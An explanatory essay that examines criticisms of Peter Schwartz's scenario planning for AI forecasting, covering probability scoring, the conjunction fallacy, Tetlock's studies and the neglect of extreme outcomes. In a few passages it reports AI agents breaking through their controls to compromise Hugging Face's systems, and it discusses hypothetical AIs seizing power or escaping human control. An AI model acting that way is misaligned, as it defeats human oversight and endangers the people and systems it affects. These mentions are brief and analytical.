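# Criticisms of Peter Schwartz's scenario planning as a tool for AI forecasting

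## What is Schwartz's scenario method, and how is it applied to AI?

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions under uncertainty. A group describes several plausible futures, usually without saying how likely each one is, and uses them to test and improve decisions it has to make now. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's early use to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Companies, governments and think tanks now apply it to artificial intelligence, where people disagree about how fast the technology will progress and how fast the economy will absorb it.

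Peter Schwartz, an American futurist, popularised the method. He trained as an aeronautical engineer, joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1972 and moved to London in 1982 to lead scenario planning at Shell. In 1988 he and several friends founded Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that taught the method to other organisations. He left GBN in 2011 for the software company Salesforce, where he is chief futures officer. His book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) is the best-known statement of the method. The 2007 review *The Current state of scenario development* credits Pierre Wack of Shell with creating the Shell/GBN matrix and Schwartz with spreading it, and describes the matrix as the default technique among consultants.

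### The method, worked through for one firm

Schwartz's procedure starts from a specific decision. Suppose the directors of an insurance company must decide, early in 2027, how the firm will handle claims for the next five years. They could rebuild the claims department around AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), leave it alone, or do something in between. A suitable starting question would be "How should we staff and equip claims?", since "What will AI be like in 2032?" is too broad.

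The group then lists driving forces, meaning developments that could change the right answer. For the insurer, these might include the reliability of AI agents, the price of running them, the regulator's view of automated refusals, customers' patience and the retirement of experienced staff. Participants rank each force by its importance to the decision and by its uncertainty. Retirements matter but are fairly predictable, so they are included in every story. The two forces that rank highest on both counts become the axes of a grid.

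For AI, an obvious pair of axes is how fast capability grows and how fast organisations adopt it. Tim O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly, starts from these two. They can move separately, as his evidence illustrates. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Yet Yale's Budget Lab found no massive shift of workers between occupations from 2022 to 2025. This independence matters because if two axes always moved together, two of the four corners would describe worlds that could hardly exist.

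Each corner of the grid gets a name and a story, with causes that lead from the present to the end state. The insurer's four might run as follows:

- **Race** (fast capability, fast adoption): agents settle most motor and household claims by 2030, and rivals that use them cut their premiums.
- **Locked gate** (fast capability, slow adoption): the agents are good enough, but the regulator wants a human signature on every refusal and the firm's old databases get in the way.
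- **Overreach** (slow capability, fast adoption): insurers install agents that stop improving, and complaints and lawsuits follow.
- **Long plateau** (slow capability, slow adoption): the department looks much as it does today, with better search tools.

How imaginative such stories are depends on who writes them. The arts and research network FoAM teaches the approach to beginners, and its text *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* warns that the results tend to be useful caricatures of the present. Nobody at the insurer has put a tail risk (an unlikely outcome with very large consequences) on either axis.

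Next, the directors test their options against each story. The invented figures below show profit or loss over five years, in millions of dollars.

| Option | Race | Locked gate | Overreach | Long plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild around agents now | +30 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Leave the department alone | −25 | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Staged plan: clean up data, automate simple claims, sign one-year contracts | +10 | +5 | +5 | 0 |

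The staged plan is a robust strategy, meaning that it does acceptably well in all the scenarios considered, although it is the best choice in only two. The last step is to choose signposts, observable events picked in advance as signs that one scenario is coming about. If the regulator approves automated refusals, Race or Overreach looks more likely. If staff still have to correct one claim in ten after two software upgrades, Overreach or Long plateau looks more likely. A signpost needs such a threshold because otherwise the directors can read any news as support for the story they already prefer.

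The directors now have a strategy and a watch list, but no probability for any of the four futures and no date by which one will arrive. The probabilities could change which plan earns more on average. If Race had a 70% chance and the other three futures split the remainder evenly, the full rebuild would earn $16 million on average and the staged plan $8 million. If Race had only a 30% chance, again with the rest split evenly, the rebuild would lose about $2.7 million on average and the staged plan would earn about $5.3 million. The two plans earn the same on average when Race has a 50% chance. Choosing the robust strategy without estimating the probability of Race may therefore be expensive, though it is still defensible if the firm could not survive a $20 million loss or if any estimate would be a guess.

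Schwartz left probabilities out because, as he warned in *The Art of the Long View*, people who see them tend to take only the most likely scenario seriously, which defeats the purpose of writing the others. Some researchers in the field still want more numbers. In an article introduced by Chermack and colleagues, Smit and Moraitis find that scenarios often lack the detail to guide a specific bid or the timing of an investment. They propose combining scenarios with game theory and with methods for valuing the freedom to wait.

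Many organisations also skip the test against real options. In another article in the same collection, Wade and co-authors read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that use scenarios for climate risk, and found that most gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed strategy. This evidence covers only climate disclosure, and firms may do more in private than they publish. But the same temptation exists with AI to stop once the scenarios are written, because a set of four vivid stories looks like a finished product.

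Practitioners tend to look for the benefit of scenario planning in how it changes what managers think is possible. González and Heracleous describe a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote three futures after a new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. One future cast the centre as an "integrator" linking NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. The integrator idea still spread, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry. The account comes from inside the organisation and has no comparison group, so the partnerships might have formed without the scenarios. A scenario planner would still count the change of mind as a success, even if no one had predicted the future correctly.

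### Schwartz and others on AI

Schwartz made his own case for AI scenarios in 2025 on *AI, Uncertainty, and the Future of Work*, an episode of the podcast Inside CVC. He called the AI revolution "the largest technological change in my lifetime" and said that its speed and scope make it necessary to look at different scenarios. He described the question of how quickly society, regulation, organisations and skills would adapt as wide open. Nearly all of his uncertainty lies on the adoption axis of the insurer's grid. He did not set out contrasting futures in the conversation, and on some subjects, including jobs, he said what he expected to happen.

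The Salesforce Futures group, which Schwartz leads, went further into storytelling with *AI Agents at Work*, a 2024 magazine about three fictional companies. Caravan Movers is a relocation firm with twelve human employees and a valuation of $1.37 billion. Walker Homes has stumbled after several mistakes, and Sandstone Services is an older maintenance company that has rebuilt itself around AI. *AI Agents at Work* places itself in the tradition of GBN and Shell, and states that "Our goal is not perfect accuracy". The three companies differ, but they belong to the same value chain and so share one world, in which AI agents already reschedule building projects and summarise meetings competently. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, includes no future in which they disappoint everybody. A fair criticism of the magazine may therefore not apply to the method in *The Art of the Long View*, which calls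 for several different worlds.

In late 2025, the publisher O'Reilly released scenarios for AI in 2026 and beyond that stay closer to the GBN model. Its staff learned scenario planning decades ago in a workshop with Lawrence Wilkinson, a co-founder of GBN. The scenarios describe two futures instead of four. In one, AI is an "economic singularity", in which systems able to do most cognitive work transform the economy within the decade. In the other, an idea from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, AI is a normal technology that takes decades to spread.

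The most practical part of the article is its list of signs to watch. Sustained heavy use of data centres over several years would point to the singularity, as would job losses across many industries or a breakthrough in robotics. Signs that AI is a normal technology include systems that still need constant human oversight, and success in coding that doesn't carry over to medicine, law or science. Ten "what if" questions follow, each with advice. O'Reilly advises companies not to depend on investors to cover 40% of their AI running costs, in case the bubble bursts. If electricity runs short, a company that can run 80% of its work on laptop-grade chips has some protection. O'Reilly calls these strategies robust, but most of them hedge against one shock, and the article does not test each one against both futures as the insurer's directors did.

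O'Reilly also brings likelihood back into the method. He disclaims prediction, then calls a mixture of the two futures the most likely outcome and bets that doubts about OpenAI's finances would be what bursts the bubble. These are forecasts without numbers, and it is hard to give advice about the future without making forecasts.

Tim O'Reilly's later essay also uses the four-way grid, but with different axes. He merges capability and adoption into a single measure of impact, because he thinks deployment is the limiting factor. The second axis is whether companies use AI to do the same work more cheaply or to do more. His four futures are the Augmentation Economy, the Slow Squeeze, the Displacement Crisis and the Great Transformation. AI capability grows in all of them, so none corresponds to the insurer's Long plateau. O'Reilly acknowledges that the second axis reflects his own convictions,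 and his robust strategy for business leaders is to aim for the "do more" half of the grid. Someone who doubted that every firm could reach that half would have drawn different axes and might have given different advice.

Other AI scenarios vary in the same way. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) uses AI progress and workforce readiness as its axes. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, arranges five storylines by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated AI development is. Both use the pace of progress as one axis, and the second reflects each organisation's concerns.

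Governments and business schools have taken up the approach too. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaces the two-by-two grid with five scenarios under three trajectories, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. Within these trajectories, it varies adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reported that the aim was to make policy more robust. In November, Scott Snyder (2026), a senior fellow at the Wharton School, wrote four scenarios for business leaders in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*. He begins with six months of conflicting signals, including the AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

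### Rival tools and how to score them

People who want to know how likely an AI future is can use other tools, such as probability forecasts, which give a numerical chance that a clearly defined event will happen by a stated date. For example, one of the insurer's analysts might estimate a 35% chance that at least one of the country's ten largest insurers will be settling most motor claims without a human decision by the end of 2029. On 1 January 2030, anyone with the data could check whether this had happened.

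Forecasters can gather such numbers in several ways. In an expert survey, specialists estimate when something will happen or how likely it is. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and sells for 35 cents implies a chance of about 35%. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score them against the outcomes.

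Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy that rewards calibration, among other things. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

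One result proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Scoring becomes informative over dozens of resolved questions, which are hard to get when AI forecasts reach decades ahead. Scenario planning has a more basic problem, because Race and Long plateau have no probabilities to put into the formula. The insurer therefore couldn't calculate a Brier score for its scenarios even with perfect records, although it could calculate one for its signposts by giving each a probability and a deadline.

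Critics of AI scenarios often confuse scenario planning with the scenario forecast, a single detailed storyline presented as a likely or representative course of events. *AI 2027* is the best-known example, and if its dates slip, that counts against it. The insurer's four stories contradict one another, so at least three of them won't happen, and that is no evidence against the exercise. Each of CFG's five storylines runs year by year, so it looks like a scenario forecast on its own, but the five diverge.

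Both kinds of writing depend on detailed stories, so both can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. A combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them, however coherent the story is.

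## Do scenarios distort judgements of how likely an AI future is?

Critics argue that a vivid scenario makes readers overrate the chance of the future it describes. They also argue that nobody can score a scenario that has no probability, so its writers can't learn from their mistakes. Adding a probability would make scoring possible, but the scenario's detail could still mislead readers.

### Scoring a claim about jobs

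Schwartz's remarks on AI and employment illustrate the scoring problem. In an undated Ipsos interview, *How AI can reduce the friction in work and life*, he said "I don't think AI's going to take a lot of jobs" and called the fear exaggerated. He expected AI to enhance many jobs by giving everybody a smart research assistant and, soon, an executive assistant.

This is a forecast, not a scenario, but it gives no number or deadline. If AI had displaced 3% of American workers by 2030, some people would call that a lot and others would call it ordinary turnover. Schwartz's supporting example adds another ambiguity. In the 1950s, banks employed rooms full of women to type statements. Mainframe computers eliminated those jobs, but the banks and the wider economy grew, and the women found other work. Whether the mainframe did "take a lot of jobs" depends on whether one counts typing jobs or total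 employment. Similarly, if call centres employed half as many people in 2035 but unemployment had not risen, a reader could judge Schwartz either right or wrong.

A scorable version might read: "Will the United States have at least 20% fewer customer service representatives in May 2030 than in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of occupations?" Someone who shares Schwartz's outlook might answer 15%. That answer's Brier score would be about 0.02 if the fall did not happen and 0.72 if it did. The question doesn't address whether AI caused the fall, because a headcount can't show that. It is also much narrower than Schwartz's view, so a fair test would need a few dozen such questions, covering many occupations and total employment.

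When forecasts aren't scored, people can explain away almost any result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock watched political advisers do this in the 1980s, when neither the left nor the right had foreseen the changes in the Soviet Union. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he called this pattern an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which experts get no feedback and make no corrections. A scenario grid carries the same risk. The insurer's four futures cover such a wide range that the world of 2032 is likely to resemble one of them, and the directors could then claim to have foreseen it.

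Scores make forecasters' errors visible, but they do not guarantee learning. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected probabilities from political experts over about twenty years, and many of them still defended their failures. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven of their excuses, including that the event nearly happened and that the forecast was right but early. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves more. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their views by only 19% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for updating probabilities, while foxes changed theirs by 59%.

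Distant deadlines are a more practical obstacle. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. Long-range forecasts can therefore be scored, but a director who has to choose a claims system in 2027 can't wait 25 years to find out which adviser to trust. Questions with deadlines a year or two away are more useful for judging advisers.

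The complaint about scoring applies to Schwartz's method as well as to his interview, since the method leaves out probabilities by design. The method would be harder to fix. A set of slides on strategic foresight from the Treasurers Roundtable (2021) describes scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The insurer would first have to turn its axes into thresholds. "Fast adoption" might mean that insurers settle at least half of motor claims without a human decision by the end of 2030. The directors could then give each corner of the grid a probability, but the story they had written for that corner would be less likely than the corner itself, and each added detail could only lower its probability further. For example, the corner that contains Race also contains worlds in which agents settle most claims and premiums don't fall.

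### How detail changes the odds

Suppose that Race needs five things to happen. AI agents become reliable enough to settle motor claims, the regulator allows it, most large insurers adopt them, the savings lead rivals to cut premiums, and customers switch in large numbers. Let each step have an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

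Each step seems likely, yet the story as a whole has only about a one in three chance of happening. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11%. Even if each of the five steps had a 90% chance, the whole story would have only a 59% chance.

This calculation can also mislead in the other direction. The 33% applies to only one way customers might leave the insurer. They might also leave because, for example, a new competitor offers better service at the same price. Similarly, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario forecast such as *AI 2027* can show that its exact storyline is unlikely, but not that its ending is unlikely, because other storylines may end the same way.

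Readers' intuitions often contradict the rules of probability, even when the readers are professionals. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in an experiment published in 1983, questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both groups used a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

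The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, as the conjunction fallacy would predict. Participants at the congress also judged a 30% fall in American oil consumption less likely (0.22%) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%).

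A scenario planner could read the result differently. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps the group that didn't read about Poland gave too low an estimate because they hadn't thought of an invasion. If so, the story helped the other group consider a possibility they might have missed, which is what scenarios are for. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they say that using them as the main way to judge probability "can be highly misleading".

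The hint can't explain another of their experiments, in which people compared both statements directly. They asked 115 undergraduates whether a man chosen at random from a health survey in British Columbia was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer is always wrong, but 58% of the students chose it. When the age described a different, unrelated man, the error rate among another 90 people fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the combination persuasive. In Schwartz's method, writers are expected to supply causal links of this kind.

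The wording of the question matters too. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. A workshop leader could ask participants to imagine 100 ways the next five years might go and count how many end in Race. But asking for percentages may not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, and 65% still gave the second group the higher figure.

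None of these questions was about AI, and each presented a single story, so they are most relevant to scenario forecasts. Schwartz's method contrasts several stories, which its users hope will keep any one of them from dominating their judgement.

### When experts imagine several futures

Chapter 7 of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* describes exercises that come closer to scenario planning. Tetlock asked some of his political experts to think through different futures for Canada, which then faced possible secession by Quebec, and for the Japanese economy. The experts in his wider study typically held doctorates and averaged 12 years' experience in their field.

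In the Canadian exercise, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts first gave probabilities for whether the country would break up. They then gave probabilities for a larger set of branches, which combined election and referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. Their probabilities for the first question added up to 1.0, as they should, but those for the branches added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

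The economist Bryan Caplan, writing in Econlib (2006), quotes Tetlock's explanation that with each vivid plotline "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". An expert who reads about Alberta making overtures to the United States finds it believable and raises its probability, but forgets to lower the other branches by the same amount. Foxes were worse affected because they are readier to take an unfamiliar possibility seriously, whereas hedgehogs tended to scoff at it. Caplan reports that the error was largest among foxes who specialised in the country concerned, perhaps because they knew enough to make every branch convincing.

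Scaling the probabilities back to 100% does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. After the scenario exercise, she gives 15% to each of four routes to a break-up, 60% in all, and a total of 98% to the various ways of staying together. These add up to 158%, and dividing each by 1.58 leaves a 38% chance of a break-up. That is nearly double her first estimate, although she has learned no new facts about Canada.

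The foxes' adjusted forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Collins reports that they fell to the level of the hedgehogs, who had been the weaker forecasters throughout the study. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and the result also depended on what happened in Canada. The country stayed together, so any exercise that made change seem more likely was bound to make the forecasts less accurate. If Quebec had left, the same exercise might have made them more accurate. Because AI changes so quickly, a push towards expecting change could help people forecast it. Probabilities that add up to 158%, however, are incoherent whatever happens.

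Tetlock also found a benefit for learning from error. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as better than they were, and LeCompte notes that exercises about the conditions of the time partly corrected their memories. An AI team that kept its old scenarios might benefit similarly, though a dated list of probabilities would be a more exact record.

A later and much larger trial produced results more favourable to scenarios. The Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes. The forecasters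 then gave probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and 85 questions counted towards their scores.

Scenario training improved forecasts modestly compared with no training, and probability training improved them slightly more. Converted into effect sizes, the published test statistics give scenario training an advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations over no training, and probability training an advantage of about 0.14 over scenario training. The researchers used a form of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 and, on yes-or-no questions, is exactly double the version used for the insurer. In a question's first week, people who worked alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Untrained forecasters were also more overconfident than trained ones.

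In *Developing expert political judgment*, a second analysis of the same tournament, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference between probability training and scenario training. They looked only at forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions, which left 384 people in the first year. Probability training improved these forecasters' scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%. Scenario training helped in both analyses, so the ranking of the two courses probably matters less than the gain from taking either.

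The course taught people to generate new futures and challenge their assumptions. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and giving competing outcomes probabilities that don't add up to one, both errors that Tetlock's earlier experts had made. The trainees gave numerical forecasts, received scores and answered questions that stayed open for 102 days on average, while a GBN-style workshop on AI in 2032 has none of these features. The trial therefore didn't test Schwartz's method, but it suggests that imagining several futures is compatible with good judgement when people also learn to keep their probabilities consistent.

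### The reply that scenarios are not predictions

Scenario planners answer these criticisms by saying that scenarios were never meant to predict. *Comparing Political Futures*, a paper on the use of scenarios in the study of world regions, observes that the approach ostensibly avoids the argument over whether social science can predict at all, by offering several possible futures and declaring that none is a forecast. The Salesforce Futures group took the same position about its magazine. On this view, several stories are useful because they loosen people's attachment to the one future they expect. Giving each story a probability would add false precision, since few people could explain how a hunch of 60% differs from one of 70%. It might also revive the habit Schwartz warned about, of reading only the most likely scenario.

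This defence is somewhat stronger for AI. Progress depends on both hardware and software, and informed guesses about when machines will match human intelligence have ranged from decades to thousands of years. Specialists who have not thought hard about the question can still name a date, which will look more precise than the thinking behind it. Writing a scenario forces them to work out how chips, algorithms and regulation affect one another. Forecasters looking a century ahead would get no feedback in time to improve, so planners could instead work in blocks of 10 to 15 years and write a new set of scenarios for each possible end point.

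But that plan soon becomes unmanageable. Four scenarios for the first block lead to 16 after the second and 64 after the third, and a team without probabilities has no principled way to decide which branches to drop. The argument from slow feedback is also weaker now that AI is developing faster. Most of what the insurer needs to know will become clear within five years, and some of it within one.

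Evidence is mixed on whether considering several stories makes people less attached to a single forecast. In Tetlock's exercises, the foxes became too open to alternatives, while the hedgehogs, who most needed to become more open, tended to return to their original forecasts once they saw that their probabilities didn't add up to one. The Good Judgment trial is more encouraging, but its trainees worked with probabilities, which helped keep their judgements in check.

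A scenario exercise also probably cannot avoid judging likelihood. The insurer's directors did not write a future in which governments ban AI agents outright, or one in which a cyberattack destroys every insurer's records. If they left these out as implausible, they judged them too unlikely to be worth the time. A group that keeps a future it considers 10% likely and discards one it considers 1% likely is using a probability threshold, which is hard to challenge if nobody states it.

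Readers then have to judge how likely each remaining future is. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a summary of joint work by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, concedes that traditional scenario planning "doesn't tell us which futures are more likely". A director still needs some view of the odds before voting to spend money. One who treats the insurer's four futures as equally likely would expect the full rebuild to lose $5 million on average and the staged plan to earn $5 million. A colleague who privately gives Race a 70% probability would prefer the rebuild, and the two could debate the plans without discovering that they disagree about the odds.

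Another problem with equal weighting is that the probabilities depend on how the scenario writers divided up the future. A reader who gives 20% to each of the five scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives 40% to any trajectory of AI progress that two of them share, only because the writers chose to write two stories about it.

A rough estimate may be all that a decision needs, though false precision is a fair worry. For the insurer, the break-even chance of Race was 50%. If the directors' range is 10% to 30%, the staged plan is better throughout that range, and they don't need to argue over whether the true figure is 15% or 25%. If their range is 30% to 70%, they have learned that the choice depends on a question they can't yet answer, and they could pay to keep the rebuild option open until the signposts make the answer clearer.

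## Do scenarios miss the most extreme AI outcomes?

Critics often charge that scenario planning workshops leave out the worst disasters. A group has time for only a few stories, and it tends to keep those that managers find believable and can act on. An unlikely catastrophe often fails both tests. The insurer's directors could argue about the chance of Race because it was one of their four futures, but nothing prompted them to consider the futures they had left out.

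Choosing scenarios only by plausibility can be expensive. Suppose an insurer has a 50% chance of losing $10 million to complaints about faulty AI agents, and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion because an intruder corrupts the AI system that handles its claims. Directors who ask only which story is more plausible will write about the complaints. But the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is $5 million for the complaints and $10 million for the intruder. The intruder could also bankrupt the firm, which the expected loss doesn't show.

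Adding the intruder would also change the directors' view of the staged plan. Suppose the plan would lose $400 million in that future, which has a 1% chance, and the four original futures share the rest equally. The plan's average profit would then fall from $5 million to just under $1 million. A $1 million offline copy of the claims records that cut the loss to $100 million would be worth buying, because it would reduce the expected loss by $3 million. The directors are unlikely to make that comparison unless somebody writes the fifth story.

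Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* describes a similar scenario workshop, in which the directors of a European bank's mortgage business missed a real disaster. They chose two groups of uncertainties, which would give four scenarios, as in Schwartz's grid. One concerned older borrowers who might be unable to repay interest-only mortgages, and the other the future of mortgage brokers. The American sub-prime crisis was months away, but the directors showed no awareness of anything that could cause it, and the bank was considering more sub-prime lending. One workshop can't show how often this happens, and many professional forecasters missed the crisis too.

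### Schwartz on the end of humanity

Many AI safety researchers worry most about a future in which AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people. Ipsos asked Schwartz in an interview whether AI experts help by sounding alarms about their own technology. He said that pessimistic scenarios about the end of humanity are "not really planning scenarios". He called them warnings and compared them with *On Thermonuclear War*, a 1960 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Schwartz believes Kahn contributed to arms control by making people think seriously about nuclear war.

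On one reading, Schwartz excludes the outcome that matters most, human extinction. When asked for his biggest worry about AI, he named deliberate falsehoods. If planners treat extinction as outside their subject, they won't test any decision against it or choose signposts that would warn of it.

On a more generous reading, he gives extinction stories a separate and useful role. All the insurer's options would do equally badly if humanity ended, so the story can't help the directors choose between them, but it might still persuade a government to act.

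The generous reading works for the insurer but not for a government deciding whether to restrict the training of powerful AI models, or for a company that trains them. Their choices could make the disaster more or less likely, so a story about losing control of an AI system gives them options to compare and signs to watch for. Kahn himself used stories about nuclear war to argue for specific preparations, including civil defence.

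Other scenario writers do include such outcomes. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists an existential threat from "rogue superintelligence" among its risks. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has a speed axis, and at its fast end AI systems automate AI research and rapidly become more capable. A scenario grid can therefore include extreme futures if its axes extend far enough.

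Schwartz's group at Salesforce is more suspicious of disaster stories. Salesforce's *In the Agentic Era, Human Imagination Must Shape the Jobs of Tomorrow* (2025) argues that science fiction such as *The Terminator* causes an "imagination warp", which makes bad outcomes seem likely rather than just possible. It quotes GBN co-founder Jay Ogilvy, who wrote that to create a negative scenario you need only "take reality as we know it and kick it to pieces". Positive scenarios are harder to write because they have to show how present problems get solved.

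Salesforce has a commercial reason to prefer hopeful stories about AI agents, but its argument could still be right. Part of it has good support, since Tversky and Kahneman's experiments showed that a persuasive story can raise people's estimates of probability. However, a disaster story being easy to write is no evidence that the disaster is unlikely. A system with many ways to fail and few ways to work is easy to imagine failing, and may also be likely to fail.

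The group also treats different fears as one. It begins with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. His forecast has a number and a deadline, so people can assess it without reference to films. Later, the group considers a world in which AI can do every task, and it still expects humans and AI to work together, an assumption that anyone worried about losing control of AI would question.

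### A disaster scenario from GBN

Schwartz has written about a tail risk, though not one involving AI. He and his GBN colleague Doug Randall wrote *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (2003) for the Pentagon. They imagined a collapse of the ocean circulation that carries warm water to Europe, basing the story on a cooling event about 8,200 years ago. In the scenario, the collapse begins in 2010, and within a decade average temperatures in northern Europe fall by up to 6°F (about 3°C) and rainfall drops by nearly 30%. Scandinavians move south, France and Germany skirmish over access to the Rhine in 2022, and the European Union is close to collapse by 2025.

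Schwartz and Randall called the story "not the most likely" future and the risk "quite possibly small", and wrote that they meant to dramatise the possible effects, not predict them. The scientists they consulted warned that the changes would probably affect only a few regions and might be considerably smaller than in the story. Some of the recommendations, such as better climate models and water management, would be useful even if the collapse never happened.

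Many journalists dropped these qualifications, though an early *Fortune* article, quoted in Boing Boing's *Pentagon warns Bush* (2004), said the study "doesn't pretend to be a forecast". Within weeks, Townsend and Harris's *Now the Pentagon tells Bush* (2004) appeared in the *Observer* under a headline saying that climate change "will destroy us", and a line below it predicted a "Siberian" Britain in less than 20 years. Democracy Now!'s *Now The Pentagon Tells Bush* (2004) reported that the Pentagon study predicted major European cities would sink beneath the sea.

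Experts also read the story as a prediction. The climate scientist Wallace Broecker, in his letter *Future Global Warming Scenarios* (2004), called it "very alarming" and wrote that it "predicts" a shutdown of the circulation within 10 to 15 years. Broecker nevertheless saw the possibility of abrupt change as a strong reason to prevent global warming, according to the Journal of Young Investigators' *Making Sense of Abrupt Climate Change, or What Would Yoda Do?* (2004). Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, told reporters that much of what it "predicts" was still speculation. His spokesman, quoted in the Sun Journal, said the study had not fully met Marshall's needs and would not go to the Secretary of Defense.

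Schwartz told Borenstein (2004), a newspaper journalist, "I did not write an impossible scenario." He thought it could happen within five to 15 years, and compared it with planning in 1983 for the end of the Soviet Union and in 1995 for terrorists crashing planes into the World Trade Center. Both of those extreme scenarios came true. Without a count of those that didn't, nobody can tell whether the planners had unusual foresight or just wrote many scenarios.

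The study shows that GBN practitioners could describe an extreme outcome when they set out to do so, but not that an ordinary workshop would produce one. Schwartz and Randall wrote one main storyline with dates, which made it look like a scenario forecast, and they gave readers no milder future to compare it with. They described the risk as "quite possibly small," so readers couldn't tell whether it was nearer 10% or 0.1%. The circulation did not collapse in 2010, but a collapse was unlikely at either probability.

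An AI scenario has since caused a similar reaction. *AI Doomsday Reports May Be Wrong. Still, They Might Save Your Company*, by the consultancy Jump Associates, describes a report by Citrini, a little-known firm. The report presented a purely hypothetical scenario in which coding agents destroyed the business models of delivery apps and payment companies. Jump Associates says that the report went viral and triggered a fall in share prices, though other news may have contributed.

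### When the worst case takes over

These episodes suggest the opposite problem, that people give an extreme story too much weight once somebody has written it. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) make this criticism of fictional AI scenarios in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They warn of "probability neglect", in which fear of an outcome stops people asking how likely it is. Their paper is about defence and security planning, not Schwartz's work in particular.

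One of their examples is an AI that is told to make paperclips and ends up exterminating humanity in a fight over resources. They consider this extraordinarily implausible and think it distracts people from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. An AI that seized power could also be catastrophic, so their complaint is partly about which catastrophe gets attention.

Planning for the wrong disaster can also make another one more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although one was very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which increased the risk of accidental war. Similarly, a government that planned only for a rival's sudden AI breakthrough might rush its own systems into use without adequate testing.

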